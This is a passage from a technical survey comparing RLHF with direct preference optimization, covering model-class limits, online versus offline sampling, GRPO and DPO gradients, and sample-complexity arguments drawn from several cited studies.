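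Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already found an advantage for DPO when the true reward lies outside the reward class. They studied rewards that are linear in known features and policies whose log probabilities are linear in such features, apart from normalization. Their bounds on lost reward include an extra error for RLHF that more data does not reduce. DPO's extra error is proportional to β times a KL divergence, and they argue that developers can control it by tuning β. They measure performance without the KL penalty, whereas Shi and colleagues include the penalty because both methods were designed to optimize the penalized reward.

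Tuning β does not always make up for a limited policy class. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, lowering β pushes DPO further toward the second-best response, and raising it only keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

**Neither class is adequate.** RLHF and DPO still lead to the same policy if the reward and policy classes match, but if one class contains the other, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues prove this with constructed examples, some of them rather artificial. In one, the reward class contains a single, wrong reward function, which rates A above C and C above B when A and B are equally good. RLHF scores 0.73 with it, while DPO stays at 0.67, because an error that favors A is harmless here.

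In another example, the reward class is larger than DPO's set of implicit rewards, yet RLHF does worse. Its reward model overestimates the gap between good and bad responses, so the policy moves too far. RLHF loses only about five millionths of a point on the RL objective, which is enough to prove that no general ranking exists but isn't evidence that RLHF is worse in practice.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the four cases that each method gives the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so the better reward should give the better policy. The lucky example shows that a reward that fits the preference data more closely is not always better in this sense. For cases where the policy class can express every reward in the reward class, they derive that improving the final policy amounts to reducing the squared error in reward gaps between pairs of responses that this policy would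 generate. The Bradley-Terry loss instead measures the error in predicted choices between responses in the dataset.

### Why new samples may not help

Shi and colleagues show that training DPO on newly labeled responses from the current policy, a natural remedy for this mismatch, does not always close the gap when the policy class is the limitation. They return to the example in which A and B are equally good, now with a reward of 12, β = 1 and θ limited to values between −2 and 2. The RL objective is highest at either limit, where it is about 9.9. Offline DPO stays at θ = 0, where the RL objective is 8, and so does online DPO, even with a sampler designed to make its updates resemble those of the RL objective.

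New comparisons of A with B continue to produce ties, and only θ = 0 can represent a tie. That setting also makes C as likely as A and B, regardless of the results of other comparisons. The example is extreme, because a gap of 12 means people would prefer C to A only about six times in a million. It proves that online sampling can fail to help, but doesn't indicate how often this happens.

Online sampling does help in a related example where the reward and policy classes match and the rewards are 24, 12 and 0. RLHF and offline DPO both settle at θ ≈ 0.75, with an average reward of 15.8. B wins its comparisons with C, which keeps θ low. As an online policy shifts toward A, it generates fewer pairs of B and C, so θ rises to its limit of 2 and the average reward rises to 21.0. Online DPO receives new preference labels in this comparison and RLHF's reward model does not, so part of the advantage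 may come from the labels rather than the direct loss.

### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, which they first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward, so they could score every policy exactly. They compared RLHF with online DPO on 10,000 training prompts, using three random seeds.

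| Component | Adequate version | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The true reward itself | Fine-tuned GPT-2 with only the last block and output layer trained |
| Policy | All layers trained | First half of the layers frozen |

RLHF did better than online DPO with the true reward and a limited policy, but worse with a limited reward model, whether or not the policy was limited too. When both the reward model and the policy were adequate, RLHF's advantage grew as Shi and colleagues scaled up the rewards. They had predicted this because online DPO's updates resemble those of the RL objective less closely when reward gaps are large.

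The results agree with the theory, but the experimental conditions only approximate the cases it describes. Freezing half the layers makes a policy less flexible, but nobody checked that the policy could represent π* with all layers trainable and could not with half of them frozen. The limited reward model was also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels, while online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward. Some of DPO's advantage may therefore come from better information rather than from the reward model's limited flexibility.

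Shi and colleagues also replaced PPO with a more stable method that fits implicit reward gaps to reward gaps on the policy's own samples. Its gradient points in the same direction as the RL objective's, so it is a reasonable stand-in for ideal reinforcement learning, but results from it are weak evidence of how PPO behaves in practice. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens and did not tune the settings extensively. They acknowledge that limited computing power kept the models small, and a 774-million-parameter model may run into limits that a model a hundred times larger does not.

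They cite several larger studies in support, but they assign each study to a case after seeing its result, partly by judging whether its reward model was good or weak. This makes the studies weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

### Which case describes present language models?

No reward network is likely to represent the exact reward behind people's choices, if such a reward exists, and no policy network is likely to represent the exact policy that is optimal for it. When both networks fall short, the theory gives no general ranking of reinforcement learning and direct preference objectives, so the useful question is which network falls further short.

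Shi and colleagues expect a policy to fall further short of its target than a reward model of the same size, because a DPO policy has a harder function to learn. This would put most systems near the case that favors RLHF. It would also explain why developers can often use a small reward model but not a small policy.

Reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policy, though. InstructGPT combined a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller network is not necessarily the more limited one, because the larger network has the harder task. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how closely implicit reward gaps can approximate people's true preferences, a current research question. The approximation error is hard to measure in a real model because the true reward is unknown.

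A shortage of parameters may not be the main problem for large models. The projection argument applies when the data contain more distinct comparisons than the network can fit at once. A model with billions of parameters can probably fit nearly all the labels in a dataset the size of UltraFeedback if it trains for long enough. DPO then doesn't have to fit some pairs at the expense of others, so the frequency of each pair matters little. The result depends on how the network generalizes to responses outside the data, which is a problem of coverage.

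In practice, developers stop training early and use low learning rates, so the policy can reach only a small part of what its network could represent. Small adapters restrict it further. Under those conditions, improving the fit to one preference pair can again worsen the fit to another, and the limits that Gopalan and colleagues describe may depend more on the training setup than on the size of the model.

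## Training on the model's own samples

Comparisons of PPO with DPO usually change two things at once: the loss, and the source of the responses. Either kind of loss can work with either source:

| | Recorded responses | The policy's own new responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct preference loss** | DPO, IPO | Online DPO, online IPO |
| **Policy gradient loss** | Off-policy REINFORCE | PPO, RLOO, GRPO |

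The lower left cell is less familiar, but Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that the update behind GRPO does not depend on fresh samples. They adapt it to responses from other policies by regularizing the updates and shaping the data distribution. Most of the evidence comes from the upper row, where researchers keep the same loss and change the samples, and from the right-hand column, where they keep the same samples and change the loss.

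### From offline to online training

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the range of options with one number, s, which counts the parameter updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses.

- In offline training, s is infinite, because the model that writes the responses never changes.
- In iterative training, the policy trains on the whole dataset, writes new responses, and starts another round. Xu and colleagues also tested DPO in this form.
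- In semi-online training, the refresh comes more often, for example every 10 or 100 updates.
- In fully online training, s is 1.

PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, so it is not perfectly on-policy either.

New responses also need new labels, which can come from a reward model, another language model, a program that checks answers, or people. A reward model trained on the original comparisons adds no information about human preferences, so it is not obvious that using it to label new samples should help.

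### The gap at equal KL divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this with the IPO loss on four datasets: TL;DR, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, used it to relabel the pairs, and treated its judgments as the truth. Offline runs trained a policy directly on the relabeled pairs. Online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labeled new pairs from the policy. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

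Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The differences were largest for summarization and helpfulness. Better tuning probably doesn't explain online training's advantage, because the offline results pool runs from a search over learning rates, β and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration. But earlier work had carefully tuned that configuration for summarization.

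Online training covers a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset does. To test whether this coverage explains the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the new policy did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. A comparison is evidently more useful when the policy is currently likely to write the responses in it.

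Training on better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues took pairs of responses from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the fine-tuned model only slightly. They see this as a conflict with theory because they expect the optimal policy to improve on the policy that generated the data. But the formula for IPO's optimum guarantees an improvement only over the reference policy, which here was the much weaker fine-tuned model.

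Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the fine-tuned model. Pairing responses from two different stages of online training helped less, even though the responses differed widely in quality. Data from near the policy's starting point resemble the data generated in the first steps of an online run.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response of each pair. The gap between online and offline training remained on most datasets, but training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. Coverage can therefore explain the gap for this loss, though not for IPO. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three tasks, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in larger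 models than in the 770-million-parameter ones.

### Better at classifying, worse at generating

Tang and colleagues also tested each policy as a classifier, treating the response with the higher implicit reward as its choice. Offline policies picked the better response in 60–70% of the pairs in the dataset. Online policies did no better than chance, yet they generated better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

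Likelihood displacement helps explain this. The log probability of the chosen responses fell in every setting, most steeply in offline training, so offline policies classified pairs correctly without becoming more likely to write the better response. An online policy keeps training on new samples of its own instead of a fixed set of pairs, so each update shifts probability between responses it currently writes.

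The preference models were more accurate than the policies, at about 70–90% on their training data. Part of this advantage may come from reading both responses together, whereas a policy scores each one separately. Even the online policies could not classify their own samples significantly better than chance. An optimal policy's implicit reward would rank those samples correctly, so none of these policies was close to optimal.

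All the tests used prompts from the training set, so they don't show how well either method generalizes to new prompts. Tang and colleagues did not test PPO, whose loss they could not easily run offline.

### When new samples help

According to Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, new samples from the current policy help most when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. The policy then has to move toward those responses in stages, and new samples provide the data for the next stage. Old samples are good enough if the reference policy already produces the best responses often.

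Suppose shorter answers are better and the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 30. Only 2.3% of its answers have 140 tokens or fewer. Once training lowers the mean to 170, with the same spread, 16% of the policy's answers are that short, so its own samples give it many more short answers to learn from.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this idea with rewards based on length. They varied how many responses PPO sampled before refreshing them, but kept the batch size for each gradient step at 64.

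| Setting | Best responses | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, which the reference policy rarely writes | Faster and better training |
| Mode Length | Near the dataset's average of 203 tokens | Almost none |
| Skew Length | As short as possible, with preference data mostly cut to short lengths | Faster and better training, with larger gaps in the reward model's score |

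Training on more recent samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. Labelers often prefer longer answers than the reference policy typically writes, so real preference data may resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, although Min Length favors shorter answers.

Taking several gradient steps on the same samples did less harm than training on stale samples. PPO performed about as well with eight steps per batch as with one, and Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's clipping. A method that trained only on the best of several samples improved with two steps per batch but got worse with many more.

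They also separated the effect of on-policy sampling from that of what they call a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of some responses. DPO and PPO both have a negative gradient, but supervised training on good responses does not. Each helped, and their benefits were complementary. DPO therefore shares the negative gradient with reinforcement learning, but offline DPO lacks the advantage of on-policy sampling.

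### Online DPO and the source of its labels

Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference between them, and takes one step on the DPO loss. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a large language model, PaLM 2-L, to choose the preferred response. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce position bias. The gradient treats each labeled pair as fixed data, so it leaves out how changing the policy changes which responses are sampled.

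On TL;DR, human raters preferred online DPO's summary 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Online versions of IPO and another direct loss, SLiC, beat their offline versions by similar or larger margins. When raters chose among online DPO, offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF (a variant of RLHF whose reward model learns from AI labels), they preferred online DPO 58% of the time.

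The methods in these comparisons also differed in who supplied their labels. Offline DPO and RLHF learned from human labels, while online DPO received new judgments from PaLM 2-L throughout training. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models as annotators. The policy was always the smallest model, PaLM 2-XS. The table gives online DPO's win rates on TL;DR, as judged by Gemini Pro.

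| Annotator | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With the weakest annotator, online DPO lost to offline DPO despite its new samples. When online DPO used the same reward model as RLAIF, which tests the loss more directly, it beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with PaLM 2-L as the annotator. Much of the 58% result therefore reflects better labels, but the rest still favors the DPO loss over RLAIF's reinforcement learning procedure.

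### When online DPO approximates the RL objective

Take two responses from the current policy, and let d* be their true reward gap and d their implicit reward gap. Averaged over possible labels, a DPO step moves the parameters along:

β[σ(d*) − σ(d)] × (∇log π_θ(y_1|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_2|x))

The policy gradient can also be written as an average over pairs. The KL-shaped reward is the true reward minus the implicit reward, so its gap is d* − d, and each pair contributes:

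½(d* − d) × (∇log π_θ(y_1|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_2|x))

When d is close to d*, the difference σ(d*) − σ(d) is approximately σ′(d)(d* − d), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Apart from a constant, the two updates then differ only by the factor σ′(d). This factor is 0.25 when d is 0 and 0.018 when d is 4, so online DPO gives too little weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart.

A sampler called PILAF corrects this by drawing such pairs more often, in proportion to 1/σ′(d). It mixes two ways of choosing a pair:

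- Draw both responses from π_θ.
- Draw one response with probability proportional to π_θ^(1+β) π_ref^(−β) and the other with probability proportional to π_θ^(1−β) π_ref^β. Compared with π_θ, the first distribution leans away from the reference policy and the second leans toward it.

The sampler chooses between them in the ratio 1 to E[e^(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))], with y and y′ drawn from π_θ. The probability of a pair, counting both orders, is then proportional to π_θ(y_1|x) π_θ(y_2|x) (2 + e^d + e^(−d)). The last factor equals 1/σ′(d), so it cancels the unwanted weight.

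Shi and colleagues prove that with this sampler, online DPO's gradient for a prompt is a positive multiple of the gradient of:

−J(π_θ) + (1/4β) E[ε (d* − d)²]

The first term is the RL objective, which training maximizes by minimizing its negative. The second is the error from treating the logistic curve as straight. If true rewards range from 0 to R_max and no implicit reward gap is wrong by more than δ, then:

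|ε| ≤ δ / (6√3 σ′(R_max + δ))

At the start of training, the implicit reward is zero, so δ can equal R_max. The bound is then 0.18 for R_max = 0.4, 0.92 for R_max = 1, and about 1,150 for R_max = 4. These are worst-case values, but the factor in online DPO's first step does fall well below a straight line when the reward gap is large. For a gap of 0.4, the factor is σ(0.4) − 0.5, or 0.099, close to the line's 0.100. For a gap of 4, it is 0.48, while the line would give 1.00.

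A preference probability is already 98% at a reward gap of 4, so it can barely rise as the gap grows further. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward directly, which may give it an advantage over online DPO even when both have the same samples. This is consistent with the GPT-2 experiments, where RLHF's lead grew at larger reward scales.

### GRPO's gradient and DPO's

The losses look more alike when rewards are binary, as in mathematics problems with checkable answers. Suppose GRPO samples K responses, of which m are right and n are wrong. Each right answer has advantage √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). Without clipping, length normalization or a KL term, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives the gradient as:

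(√(mn)/K) × (average ∇log π_θ over right answers − average ∇log π_θ over wrong answers)

A DPO step has the same form for a single pair, with weight β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)). Both methods raise the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones. With eight responses, GRPO's weight is 0.50 if four are right, 0.33 if one is right, and zero if all or none are right.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* calls the two methods equivalent up to positive weighting. This equivalence is weak, because it also covers the unweighted loss that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat the word "when". The weights determine when training stops. DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, while GRPO's depends only on the share of correct answers.

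*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the similarity to simplify GRPO to two responses per prompt. If exactly one is right, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get zero. This version kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, while generating 12.5% as many responses and taking 21% of the training time.

Groups of two also remove the distortion that comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy answers correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer in a group of two has an average advantage of 0.9, because the other answer is wrong 90% of the time. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantage from 0.9 to 3. For binary rewards, GRPO with groups of two therefore follows the ordinary policy gradient on average, apart from clipping and length normalization, even though its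 updates resemble DPO's.

### Semi-online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues compared the DPO and GRPO losses directly, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both methods used the policy's own responses, with labels from the same source. DPO trained on one pair of responses per prompt, while GRPO trained on the whole group. Their version of GRPO was fully on-policy and did not divide by response length.

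For the verifiable task, they trained on problems from the NuminaMath dataset and used a program to check the final answers. For DPO, they paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. The table gives accuracy on three sets of test problems.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
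| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

GRPO beat offline DPO by 4.4 points on Math500, but online DPO scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO, well within the standard error. Refreshing DPO's training responses every 100 updates was enough to close the gap with GRPO.

For the open-ended task, they trained on user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored responses with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B. DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. These are the results with GPT-4o as the judge, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2:

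| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 59.1% | 54.3% |

On AlpacaEval 2, GRPO scored 19.7 points higher than offline DPO but 3.7 points lower than online DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 16.1 points higher than offline DPO but only 3.9 points higher than online DPO. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, online DPO scored higher than GRPO on both benchmarks.

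In these experiments, new samples account for all of reinforcement learning's advantage on mathematics and for most or all of it on open-ended requests. On mathematics, changing how DPO used the samples, either by pairing every right answer with every wrong one or by adding the GRPO loss to DPO's, did not substantially change the results. However, the experiments used only one starting model and did not include PPO.

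Online DPO loses much of DPO's efficiency because it has to generate responses and needs something to label them. It still needs no value function, and each step trains on only two responses per prompt. With semi-online training, developers can also generate responses in parallel with the updates, since the model that generates them stays fixed for s steps.

### Instability when a model trains on its own output

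Online training can also make a model's responses less varied. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply with every method except offline DPO. They measured offline DPO's entropy on responses from the original model, so they could have missed a fall. Online DPO's responses sometimes became extremely short when the reference policy stayed fixed. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, and refreshing the responses only every 100 updates made training too unstable to use.

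*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes the feedback that arises when a model trains on its own samples. It focuses mainly on IPO, whose optimum depends on which responses the sampler favors. Under certain conditions, a sampler that draws good responses more often widens the gaps between them, which makes the next policy more concentrated.

The effect compounds if each new policy also becomes the next reference policy. In the A, B, C example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a uniform starting policy and β = 0.1, the first round of IPO makes B about 8 times as likely as A. Each later round multiplies that ratio by about 10, so the policy soon produces B almost every time. When preferences are cyclic, the policy can instead oscillate without settling. Chen and colleagues prove that both problems can also occur with DPO, and they identify settings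 that guarantee convergence. The risk is greatest when updates are aggressive and nearly all samples come from the current policy, so mixing in older responses can make training more stable.

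## Whether a separate reward model learns more from limited data

The fourth premise of the equivalence argument is that the data show how often people prefer each response in a pair. Real datasets are too small for that, so the reward model and the DPO policy both have to estimate preferences from incomplete evidence, and one may do so more accurately than the other.

A reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO adds no information about people's preferences, yet policies trained on its labels are often better than policies trained directly with DPO. Swamy and colleagues proved when the two methods should give the same policy and tested six explanations for why their results differ.

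### The same loss on different pairs

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization data. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the DPO policy and made one pass through the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. The reward model differed from the policy only in its final layer, which outputs a score.

For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new preference pair. The policy then trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss, learning rate and β as in offline DPO. It generated all the summaries before this training began, so "online" here means a single round of the iterative training described in the previous section.

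With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's when both started from the fine-tuned model and took the same number of steps. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and it helped more than a second offline pass over the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

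The second comparison is less controlled than the first, because the pairs may not be the only difference. The extra online round uses the offline DPO policy as its new reference policy, which lets it move further from the fine-tuned model, while offline DPO keeps the original reference. According to an appendix, online training also multiplies the network's outputs by 10 before turning them into probabilities, to match the low sampling temperature. A given change in the network then has a larger effect on the loss.

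### Six explanations

| Proposed reason for the advantage | Evidence from Swamy and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Samples from the policy are valuable in themselves | The reward model's labels add no information about preferences |
| Offline DPO fails to stay near the reference policy | The gap appears even when both methods use the same regularizer |
| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Nearly tripling the number of online pairs barely changed the win rate |
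| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the offline DPO policy when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones |
| The reward is simpler than the policy it implies | Consistent with most of the results, and with two further tests |

Tang and colleagues reached the first explanation after ruling out others. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has identified how on-policy samples would help when their labels come from a model trained on the old data. They acknowledge, though, that redundant data can make a problem computationally easier to solve, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku helps a solver even if the original clues already determine the answer.

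They tested this possibility by adding posts from the supervised fine-tuning data, which produced almost no improvement. But the added posts did not make the samples match the current policy more closely, so the test is weak evidence against the kind of benefit that Tang and colleagues found, which depended on training on samples in the order the policy produced them.

To test the fourth explanation, Swamy and colleagues replaced the TL;DR comparisons with pairs of summaries from the fine-tuned model, labeled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model then did only about as well as offline DPO. They find this unsurprising because the reward model is only relabeling samples from the same model. But the reward should still be simpler than the policy, so their explanation also predicts an advantage for online DPO here. The result fits better with the view that offline DPO suffers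 from training on other models' responses. It is harder for that view to account for the further gain from an online round after offline DPO, though the new reference policy may have contributed.

For the fifth, they compared three ways of scoring a summary: an ordinary reward model, the sum of a policy's token log probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log probabilities. On held-out comparisons, the reward model was best and the implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each method picked the best of a large number of new summaries. Better performance on unfamiliar summaries may therefore follow from better performance on familiar ones, but the better performance on familiar ones still needs an explanation.

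### A simple reward and a complicated policy

The sixth explanation, which Swamy and colleagues favor, is that judging a response is often easier than producing one. They call this difference a generation-verification gap. In a maze, one of their examples, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to choose the right turn at every point, so it needs comparisons that cover all of them.

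If the reward model and the policy use the same network, each is chosen from equally many functions, and a standard statistical argument implies that they need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues explain how a reward model could still need less by assuming that large neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. Fitting the reward model then finds a simple reward, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

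Direct training would provably find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only that smaller set of policies, provided the networks can represent the solutions. The only known practical way to impose this restriction is to learn a reward first.

One piece of evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write is that reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of N summaries. Reward models much larger than the policy were no better. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage of online training would disappear on tasks without a generation-verification gap, and they tested this in two ways:

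- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, the policy has almost nothing to plan. Online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by only about 1 point.
- **ROUGE-L as the reward.** This metric measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in order, in the new summary. A model that could predict the score would have to know the reference summary, and could then simply write it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO brought a little, so the policy had not reached its limit.

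Both predictions came true, but other explanations are possible. The sampling temperature was low, so many of the 25 two-word summaries may have been identical, which would leave little contrast between the best and the worst. The reference summary for ROUGE-L is not part of the prompt, so the reward model may have been inaccurate. Reporting its accuracy on both tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

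A clear online advantage on a task whose reward is as complicated as its best policy would count against the hypothesis. So would a gap that persisted no matter how much data were available, because enough comparisons should eventually determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues found a gap of 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried and concluded that TL;DR is far too small for that. A constant gap over this limited range is therefore compatible with their hypothesis but does little to support it. They also expect larger gaps in long conversations and agentic tasks, which require more planning. They describe the hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it, not as proved.

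### Judging answers without being able to write them

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) raises the main objection. It proves that a policy's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never generates a correct answer.

For a reward gap of δ, the construction multiplies the probability of each correct answer relative to the incorrect ones by e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 148. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy solves it about once in 7 million, even though its implicit reward is higher for every correct answer than for any incorrect one.

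They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every graph. They trained one Pythia-1B model as an ordinary reward model and another with the DPO loss. On new graphs, the reward model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% correctly. The DPO model did not generate a single correct cycle, even for the training graphs.

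So a task can have solutions that are hard to generate and easy to verify without putting the implicit reward at a disadvantage. This refutes the simplest version of the argument, but not every version. When the reference policy almost never finds a cycle, the soft value q* stays nearly flat until the last few tokens, and the policy can do all the checking at the end. In summarization, by contrast, the reference policy often writes good responses, and early words affect how good the rest is likely to be. The DPO policy may then have to learn much more than whether the finished text is good.

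### Error bounds and the number of features

Nika and colleagues approached the question mathematically. They used the linear setting described earlier, with d_R features for the reward and d_P for the policy, and assumed that both classes contain the right answer. They bounded how much reward each method loses after learning from n comparisons. Leaving out constants, logarithms, coverage factors and a cost that comes from the KL penalty itself, the bounds are:

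- RLHF: √(d_R/n)
- DPO: d_P/(βn)

The table gives these values for β = 0.1 and a reward with 100 features. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 1 or more gives no information.

| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO, 100 policy features | DPO, 1,000 policy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with little data and DPO with a lot. They add that language models usually have more features than there are comparisons in the training data, which favors RLHF. However, their theorem for DPO requires a minimum number of comparisons, so it may not apply when there are fewer comparisons than features.

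The comparison also depends on β. RLHF can set β close to zero to avoid the loss from the KL penalty, but DPO's error grows without limit as β approaches zero. The best β for DPO is about √(d_P/n), which gives an error of about the same size. With this β, the two bounds differ only in the number of features.

The difference in the number of features is more convincing than the difference in rates. If the reward and the policy use the same features, fitting the reward model and training with DPO are the same logistic regression, and Shi and colleagues note that the two methods then need equally many samples. At the same β they also produce the same policy, so the contrast between √(d/n) and d/(βn) must come partly from how Nika and colleagues derived the bounds. If the policy does need more features than the reward, learning it would take more data. Nika and colleagues argue that this is more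 likely in tasks with a sequence of dependent decisions, and they extend their bounds to such tasks.

### A sparse reward

Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward model has an advantage even though it and the policy have the same number of features and can both represent the right answer. A response has two tokens, each described by d features. The reward depends on only k of the first token's features, plus a second-token part that both methods are given.

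The reward model therefore has k important weights to find. The DPO policy also has to account for what the reference policy is likely to write after the first token. In this task, that part of q* depends on all d features, so the policy has d weights to find. Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward gaps between the two responses in each pair:

| Model | Method of estimation | Error, up to constants |
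|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Best fit with at most k nonzero weights | k log d / n |
| Reward model | Penalty on the total size of the weights | √(k log d / n) |
| DPO policy | Maximum likelihood | d/n |
| DPO policy | Any method | At least d/n |

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so the reward model needs roughly one-fourteenth of the data. The reduction is smaller when the reward is less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used 4.2–7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the data needed by a factor of only two to three.

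Several assumptions carry the result:

- **Linearity.** The reward and the policy's token scores are linear in known features, and Shi and colleagues chose the features so that the policy's target would not be sparse.
- **Known sparsity.** The best estimator needs to know k. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which developers use for reward models, has an error of d/n, the same as DPO.
- **A tailored estimator.** Finding the best fit with at most k nonzero weights can mean searching through every set of k features. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 features out of 1,000.
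- **Special data.** Both tokens in each recorded response are the same, and both methods receive the correct weights for the second token.

The penalty in the second row of the table is practical to compute, but its bound does not establish an advantage over DPO. The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least about d², which is about a million comparisons for 1,000 features. With that many comparisons and k = 10, the bound for the penalized reward model is about 0.008, while DPO's error is about 0.001. The theorem therefore proves a separation only for the impractical estimator, and only when data are plentiful.

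The lower bound also assumes that the reference policy's contribution to q* is unknown. A learner with access to the features and the reference policy could in principle calculate that contribution and subtract it, leaving a sparse problem, but standard DPO does not do this. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimators are tailored to the task and that the theorem does not directly extend to three or more tokens. They still expect the problem to be general, because q* can hide a simple structure in the reward.

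They also compared the two kinds of reward on real data. Starting from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large model, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. With both kinds of label, the reward model's advantage over the implicit reward appeared as the number of pairs fell.

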